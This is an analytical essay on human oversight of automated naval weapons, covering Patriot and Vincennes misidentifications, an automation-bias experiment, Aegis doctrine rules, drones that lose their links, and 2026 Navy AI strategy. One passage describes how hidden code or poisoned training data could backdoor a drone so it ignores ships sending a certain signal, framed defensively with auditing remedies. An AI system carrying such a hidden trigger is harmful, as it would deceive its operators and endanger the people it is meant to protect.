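During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 within a week and a half, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. On the Vincennes, by contrast, the crew made the error even though their screens were correct.

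Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the two mistaken shootdowns amount to only one for every 20,500 sorties. Because the Patriots engaged just nine Iraqi missiles, those two shootdowns were also 18 percent of their eleven engagements, the figure the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calls unacceptable. As with the destroyer in the peacetime strait, the share is high because almost every aircraft in the sky was friendly.

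There is good evidence that the Army had prepared its crews to defer to the Patriot missile system. The Defense Science Board found that the system's procedures were largely automatic, which made sense against a heavy missile attack, and that operators had learned to trust the software. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of all the aircraft around them had "atrophied".

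The operators' actions in each case are less certain. Galdorisi and Tangredi say the batteries were in automated mode, but Kahn and colleagues report that in some incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. If so, those errors occurred with a human in the loop. The Defense Science Board cautions that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes.

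The operators also had little to check the classification against. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and batteries had weak links to other radars and sometimes even to their own headquarters. Accepting the computer's answer may have been automation bias, but it may also have been the best guess available. The crews needed independent information and a procedure that made them look for it before firing, particularly when enemy missiles were rare. A clearer display would not have helped, because it would have shown the same wrong answer. The board recommended more oversight and control by operators.

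The two accidents complicate the case for decision aids, because more authoritative screens might have convinced the Vincennes's crew, but Patriot crews already believed theirs. To help both crews, an aid would have had to show the evidence behind a label and make contradictions hard to miss. Kahn and colleagues note that Aegis and Patriot work in very similar ways, but that the Navy favoured human decisions and the Army automatic ones. Organisation matters too, since each approach led to a disaster.

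### Experiments on overreliance

Accident records can't show how common automation bias is, because nobody counts the times an operator catches a mistake. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin measured it in an experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from an earlier nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had some university education.

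Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random. They counted it as automation bias when someone switched to the AI's wrong answer in the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to prove the AI wrong.

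| Measure | Cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets made the error less than half as often. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to them. This is sensible behaviour that a navy would want from its officers.

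But the experiment doesn't show that military training caused the difference. Knowledge of AI and experience with it did not predict who made the error. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become much more familiar. The public also scored only 52 percent on practice questions with two possible answers, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, though such adjustments are never perfect.

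Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds. That figure probably exaggerates distrust. The number of rounds they counted matches the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which people's first answer was already right and they had nothing to change.

People with only seconds to look can still resist a wrong suggestion when they have clear evidence of their own, which is encouraging for a ship's combat team. But a radar contact is seldom as clear as a picture of a wing. The advice in the easy rounds was also wrong at least 40% of the time, far more often than any navy would tolerate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more automation-bias errors with aids that are consistently very accurate, so sailors who have seen an aid succeed for months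 may do worse than the cadets. The experiment also didn't test errors of omission, such as missing a threat because the aid raised no alarm, which is the main danger with the Triton's filter.

Hay describes a NASA experiment on flight crews, which are closer to a ship's team. Researchers gave some crews electronic checklists with automated cues and others a paper checklist. When the cues were wrong, the crews with electronic checklists made the wrong choice more often and talked less before deciding. Hay gives neither the number of crews nor the error rates, so his account doesn't show how large the effect was.

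Members of a flight crew, like those of a ship's watch team, are supposed to catch one another's mistakes, and an aid that makes them talk less weakens that protection. But talking is not enough, since the Vincennes's crew talked constantly and still spread a false report. A useful drill would have one sailor read the altitude from the screen whenever another reports a change. Hay wants the Army to study such habits in realistic exercises with tired soldiers, because nobody yet knows how strong automation bias will be in combat. The Navy could do the same in its simulators.

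### When the commander has seconds

Reading a list of pros and cons takes time that a captain may not have. In *Trust in the Machine*, Montgomery (2019), a Navy commander at the Naval War College, imagines a destroyer near a Chinese-held reef with Aegis set to wait for an operator's permission. Missiles approach at three times the speed of sound, and the crew hears the alarm with fewer than five seconds left. Even an earlier warning might not help much. Such a missile covers about a kilometre a second near sea level, so a ship that detected it 25 kilometres away would have about 25 seconds. Rogers took about that long to decide after the first report that the airliner was descending.

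In that time, no captain can exercise the judgment Galdorisi and Tangredi require. Montgomery concludes that a human in the loop cannot be the safeguard against a machine's mistakes. Galdorisi and Tangredi partly accept the point when they quote Robert Work, who wanted only humans to decide on lethal force but also wanted a machine that could protect people from attacks at machine speed. They never reconcile this with their statement that military operators "will always be in-the-loop".

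The captain can still exercise judgment before an attack. Aegis crews write "doctrine statements", if-then rules that sort contacts by speed, height, course, position and identification signal. A captain could allow automatic fire only at objects that fly lower and faster than any airliner, in one direction and for a few hours. At other times, a key-operated switch can keep the missiles from launching. The Triton's commander does something similar by setting the acceptable risk before launch. During the attack, a human can at most supervise the system and override it, but the captain has already made a real decision about a class of targets and can answer for it.

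This works only if the rule fits the situation. The Patriot's automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but were dangerous when many friendly aircraft were flying. Aegis operators told Montgomery that they lacked confidence in the system, partly because they didn't understand how the doctrine statements interact. A captain could therefore authorise more than intended. Crews could reduce that risk by testing new rules on recordings of local air traffic before switching them on, and again whenever the ship moves or the threat changes.

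A simple rule based on aircraft speed would not have protected Flight 655, which was flying at about 380 knots, within the 350 to 400 knots at which Iranian F-14s patrolled. But Rogers had known of a possible threat for about four minutes, long enough for someone to check the altitude. Commanders who choose targets on land often have longer. In the war on Iran, according to Kahn and colleagues, the Maven system gave senior commanders information in minutes, when it used to take hours or days. They could use some of the time saved to check the target, but a ship's crew with a missile 25 seconds away doesn't have time to do that.

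## The 2024 book and the problem of lost communications in wartime

Galdorisi and Tangredi reused the title of their 2021 paper for a book, *Algorithms of Armageddon*, which the Naval Institute Press published in March 2024. The book is gloomier than the paper and deals more with competition against China and Russia, whereas the paper was mostly about what software could do for a commander at sea. Since 2021, Tangredi has also argued that some unmanned systems will have to make lethal decisions by themselves in a war with a strong opponent, a possibility the paper had ruled out.

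### What the book argues

In *Preparing Today for Tomorrow's AI Wars*, Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, lists five points that Galdorisi and Tangredi want Americans to accept: AI makes tyranny more effective, the world will not agree on how to handle AI, arms control treaties cannot effectively constrain it, Silicon Valley is ambivalent about defence, and the United States will lose the military AI race without a large, direct effort. Yet Gerstell says they prefer a global treaty that limits first strikes with AI weapons and requires human control over lethal ones. Such a treaty has little chance if they are right that the world will not agree and that treaties cannot effectively constrain AI. Gerstell calls the treaty laudable but unlikely, or at least distant.

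The book seems to set a looser standard for human control than the paper, which required an operator in the loop before an unmanned system fired. Catherine Batch, who reviewed the book for the Australian Army's research centre, reports that Galdorisi and Tangredi consider oversight essential but accept a human either in the loop or on it. They accept the second arrangement even though they warn that the machine may then act too fast for the human to intervene.

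They still hope that people and machines will do better together than either does alone. Chris O'Flaherty (2025), writing in the Naval Review, says they illustrate this with chess. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, knowledgeable players assisted by a chess program beat supercomputers. But both players in chess can see the whole board, so the example doesn't show how much a person helps when an enemy has hidden or faked the data.

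The book's account of the arms race is harder to assess. Batch writes that Galdorisi and Tangredi think China benefits because it can make companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance hand over their algorithms, while complex rules keep small American firms out of defence contracts. They say Russia needs AI because it is short of people of fighting age, and they conclude that the United States "is losing the AI arms race". Admiral James Stavridis, a former NATO commander who endorsed the book, told CNN that the United States was marginally ahead and China was closing the gap, according to a transcript in Americans for Stronger Navy's *AI and the US Navy*.

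Syed Ahmed Ali, of the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies in Islamabad, found few Chinese or Russian officials and officers among the book's sources, which weakens its comparison. Gerstell thought its picture of Silicon Valley was already dated, since investors were eager to back defence start-ups and large companies had become less reluctant to do defence work after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Pentagon's later reliance on commercial language models supports his view.

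Most reviewers recommend the book as an introduction. In the CIA's journal Studies in Intelligence, agency analyst Ana P. (2026) praised its short history of AI and the chapter calling for a national conversation about military use, but thought the book covered too much, making some chapters "chaotic and disjointed". The US Army War College's summary of Kevin Boyce's review (2025) emphasises the AI race and the argument that America must master these algorithms to remain dominant. O'Flaherty noted that some statements about the law of war did not match British teaching.

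Ali's criticisms are the most serious. He found nothing in the book on nuclear deterrence and says it avoids the "black box" problem, in which nobody can see how an algorithm reached its answer. The 2021 paper had at least raised the question of how operators could be responsible for a system they didn't understand.

### Missing data and code of unknown origin

O'Flaherty credits the book with recognising that AI can make poor decisions when it has too little data, not only when someone has deceived it. He expects the shortage of data to matter most when fighting destroys the sensors that supply it. Tangredi raised the same problem at AFCEA West, a defence conference in San Diego. *Navy Academics*, GovCIO Media & Research's undated report of his remarks, calls him the Leidos chair, so he spoke after March 2019.

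Tangredi asked how to build a system that works with incomplete data, and whether at some point it stops giving a useful answer. Past that point, he said, "it's no longer a useful tool". The article gives no threshold. One way to look for one is to work out how much a flag from the aid should change the captain's mind. The table below shows this for the aid on the invented destroyer as it gradually becomes less accurate, which might happen when it loses sensors. As before, one contact in a hundred is hostile in the peacetime strait and one in four in open war.

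| Hostile contacts flagged | Harmless contacts flagged | Flags that are correct, peacetime | Flags that are correct, open war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 16% | 86% |
| 85% | 15% | 5% | 65% |
| 70% | 30% | 2% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% | 1% | 25% |

In the bottom row, the aid is no better than a coin toss. It stops being useful before that point, and how soon depends on the decision. An aid that flags 70 percent of hostile contacts and 30 percent of others is nearly useless in peacetime. In open war, its flag raises the chance that a contact is hostile from 25 to 44 percent, which is a good reason to point another sensor at the contact but a poor reason to fire. A navy could measure how quickly an aid degrades by switching off its sensors one at a time in trials, and could require the aid to warn the crew when too few are working.

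Tangredi also wanted the Navy to audit how its AI was developed. He was concerned that AI systems are open source, meaning they use code anyone can read and reuse, and that potential opponents could have written some of that code in order to exploit it. For example, a few hidden lines might make a drone ignore any ship that broadcasts a certain signal. Testers wouldn't notice the flaw unless someone sent that signal. Inspectors could use a record of who wrote and changed each part of the code to decide where to look.

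Such a record would have to include the training data, because poisoned data can produce the same behaviour without any suspicious code. Open source also helps the Navy, which can inspect the code itself instead of relying on a supplier's word.

### When a drone loses its link

Defense Daily's *Navy AI Expert* reports Tangredi's argument that unmanned systems in wartime will need to make lethal decisions without direct human input. The article is undated, but its photograph is from October 2023, so it was published then or later. Tangredi contrasted the Triton drone, which operators in the United States control remotely, with "a coming conflict with a technological near peer". The contrast implies that such an enemy could break the connection. An article in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Proceedings* makes this point explicitly. It draws on the war in Ukraine, where the radio link between pilot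 and drone is the easiest part to attack, and concludes that drones in the next major war will have to do more without transmitting.

The Triton is an unarmed scout, so an armed boat makes a better example. The photograph in Defense Daily shows one, a T-38 Devil Ray with small missiles, in a Navy exercise in the Arabian Gulf. If the destroyer sends a similar boat 50 nautical miles ahead with orders to attack enemy missile boats, someone must decide beforehand what the boat will do if the enemy jams the link.

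**It can return.** This is the safest choice for neutral ships, but it lets the enemy clear the area by jamming alone. The boat might also lead the enemy to the destroyer. Returning makes more sense for a scout like the Triton, which has a report to deliver.

**It can stay and hold fire.** The boat keeps collecting information and may regain the link. Meanwhile, the enemy can sink or capture it, or send missile boats past it towards the destroyer.

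**It can act on its prior orders.** Of the three choices, only this one keeps the weapon useful under jamming, and Tangredi's argument requires it. But the orders go out of date. After half an hour, a ship moving at 20 knots could be anywhere within 10 nautical miles of its last known position, an area of about 314 square nautical miles. After three hours, the area is about 11,300 square nautical miles. The boat therefore can't rely on an operator's earlier identification and has to identify the target again by itself.

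The traffic may change too. If the boat's software is as accurate as the aid in the top row of the table, 14 of every 100 contacts it flags in open war are harmless. If merchant ships and fishing boats then return until only one contact in a hundred is hostile, 84 of every 100 flagged contacts will be harmless, and nobody will be able to send the boat a signal to stop, even if there is a ceasefire.

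The enemy also chooses when to jam. An enemy who knows that the boat may fire when it loses its link could wait until a ferry is nearby, then jam the link and imitate a missile boat's radar. Tangredi expects the most false data from the same opponent that is best able to cut the link. He argues convincingly that remote control will often fail in such a war, but that doesn't make the machine's judgment reliable.

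People can make the same mistake when they lose contact. Galdorisi and Tangredi describe the Iranian officer who shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, killing 176 people. Iran had just fired ballistic missiles at US forces and expected a counterattack. Someone in its chain of command warned of incoming cruise missiles. The officer tried to get permission to shoot, could not reach his command centre and fired two missiles.

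Ali treats the case as evidence for the book's claim that people cannot match the speed and reliability of machines. But a machine that received the same false warning might also have fired. A rule against firing without permission would have saved the airliner, provided the officer obeyed it. If the cruise missiles had been real, the same rule could have led to Iranian deaths.

### Judgment before launch

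In 2021, Galdorisi and Tangredi wrote that military operators "will always be in-the-loop". The jammed boat doesn't wait for input and nobody can intervene, so the human is out of the loop, even if a commander gave approval before launch. The 2021 statement can't be reconciled with Tangredi's later argument. He may have changed his mind, or he may be predicting what navies will have to do in war without welcoming it. According to Americans for a Stronger Navy's summary of an interview with him, he wanted AI to be reliable, safe and properly governed, which fits either explanation.

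Judgment before launch is easier to reconcile with Pentagon policy. The 2012 directive that Galdorisi and Tangredi quote calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require that judgment at the moment of firing. According to The Washington Times (2024), the Pentagon interpreted its 2023 policy as allowing human judgment to replace human beings. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the newspaper that someone would always be accountable.

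It also fits the principle that commanders answer for what their machines do, if they can foresee well enough what they are approving. A captain who relies on Aegis doctrine statements stays aboard and can turn the system off, but the commander of an unmanned boat whose communications are jammed has to get everything right beforehand. This is realistic for a two-hour mission against large warships in waters that merchant traffic has left. It is much less realistic for a week near a busy coast, where the commander would be approving attacks in circumstances nobody can predict. "Commander's Intent for Machines", Matthew Corbett's article for the Modern War Institute (2026), discusses how to control unmanned systems when communications are poor. Its title describes the task well, although human subordinates can often tell when an order no longer serves its purpose.

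### The case for a legal minimum

The Pentagon can revise or reinterpret its own policy, and in a losing war it would be under pressure to do so. A law or treaty would be harder to set aside. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) gives a reason to think that law could help. It argues that institutions create any accountability gap through deliberate or negligent choices, and that AI does not create one by itself. The danger is that leaders use confidence scores and procedures as a "moral car wash" and stop feeling that the killing is their own act. If so, a law could at least require a named officer to approve each mission. In *Losing the Loop*, the Institute for National Strategic Studies argues that the question is now how to define, enforce and sustain people's involvement, rather than whether they are involved.

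Naval law already has a rule for weapons that nobody controls anymore. The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. A contact mine can explode whether a warship or a ferry hits it, so the rule limits how long it stays dangerous.

The main objection to a law requiring a person to approve every shot is that enemies may not comply. In 2021, Galdorisi and Tangredi worried that authoritarian rivals, especially Russia, were less committed to keeping a human in the loop. Inspectors would also struggle to tell whether a drone had waited for permission, since a software update could change its behaviour overnight. A navy that obeyed the law would lose the use of its armed drones whenever the enemy jammed their communications, so the law would probably be abandoned within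 the first weeks of a major war.

A minimum designed for lost links would have a better chance. Before launch, a named officer would approve the kinds of target, the area and a deadline, after which the weapons would lock unless the link returned. The navy could still fight under jamming, and it would have its own reason to comply, because a drone acting on old orders also endangers friendly ships. The deadline would be the hardest part to negotiate, since a two-hour limit would suit a patrol boat but not a submarine drone that takes days to reach its station.

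### Navy policy and practice in 2026

The war on Iran has not settled whether armed drones can safely act out of contact. The AI targeting tools that Foreign Policy described are decision aids, and the people using them could ask for more information. Iran was also probably less able to cut American communications than China would be.

In July 2026, the Navy adopted a strategy that addresses lost communications more directly. Acting Secretary Hung Cao signed it, and it took effect immediately (U.S. Navy, *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data*, 2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the seven-page document contains more than a dozen instructions, sets up an AI War Council and treats data and AI as being as integral to combat as people and munitions. *Navy develops strategy to weaponize data, AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Cao wants an "AI-first" fleet that makes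 faster and better decisions.

The strategy describes a five-stage cycle in which, according to MeriTalk, the Navy collects data, moves it to where computers can process it, controls access to it, analyses it, and then tests and uses the results. The second stage includes moving data from ships and aircraft with poor communications. If that stage fails, the later ones have no new data to work on, much as Tangredi feared when he asked about shrinking data. No stage is devoted to checking whether an enemy has falsified the data, although the Navy could do this during analysis or testing.

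John Babick wants ships to depend less on moving data. In *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027* (an XO, or executive officer, is a ship's second in command), which the Center for International Maritime Security published the same month, he calls AI that relies on distant servers "a peacetime tool wearing a warfighting costume". He argues that shipboard AI must run on the ship's own computers because an enemy may block the network for long periods and transmitting can reveal the ship's position.

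Running the software aboard would keep a decision aid working after the satellite link drops, though only with data from the ship's own sensors. It would help an armed drone less, because there is no officer aboard to authorise a shot. Babick's main examples are also less dangerous than choosing targets, as he wants AI to spot patterns in maintenance records, summarise logs and find emergency instructions while a compartment is flooding.

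Even for maintenance, he wants the software to show which past pattern led to a warning and the warning's confidence level. Sailors often work six hours on and six off for weeks. He wants them to trust the aid enough to use it, but not so much that they stop thinking. He also asks whether losing the AI in a major battle would expose a weakness the crew had never trained for. A captain could find out by switching it off during an exercise without warning the crew.
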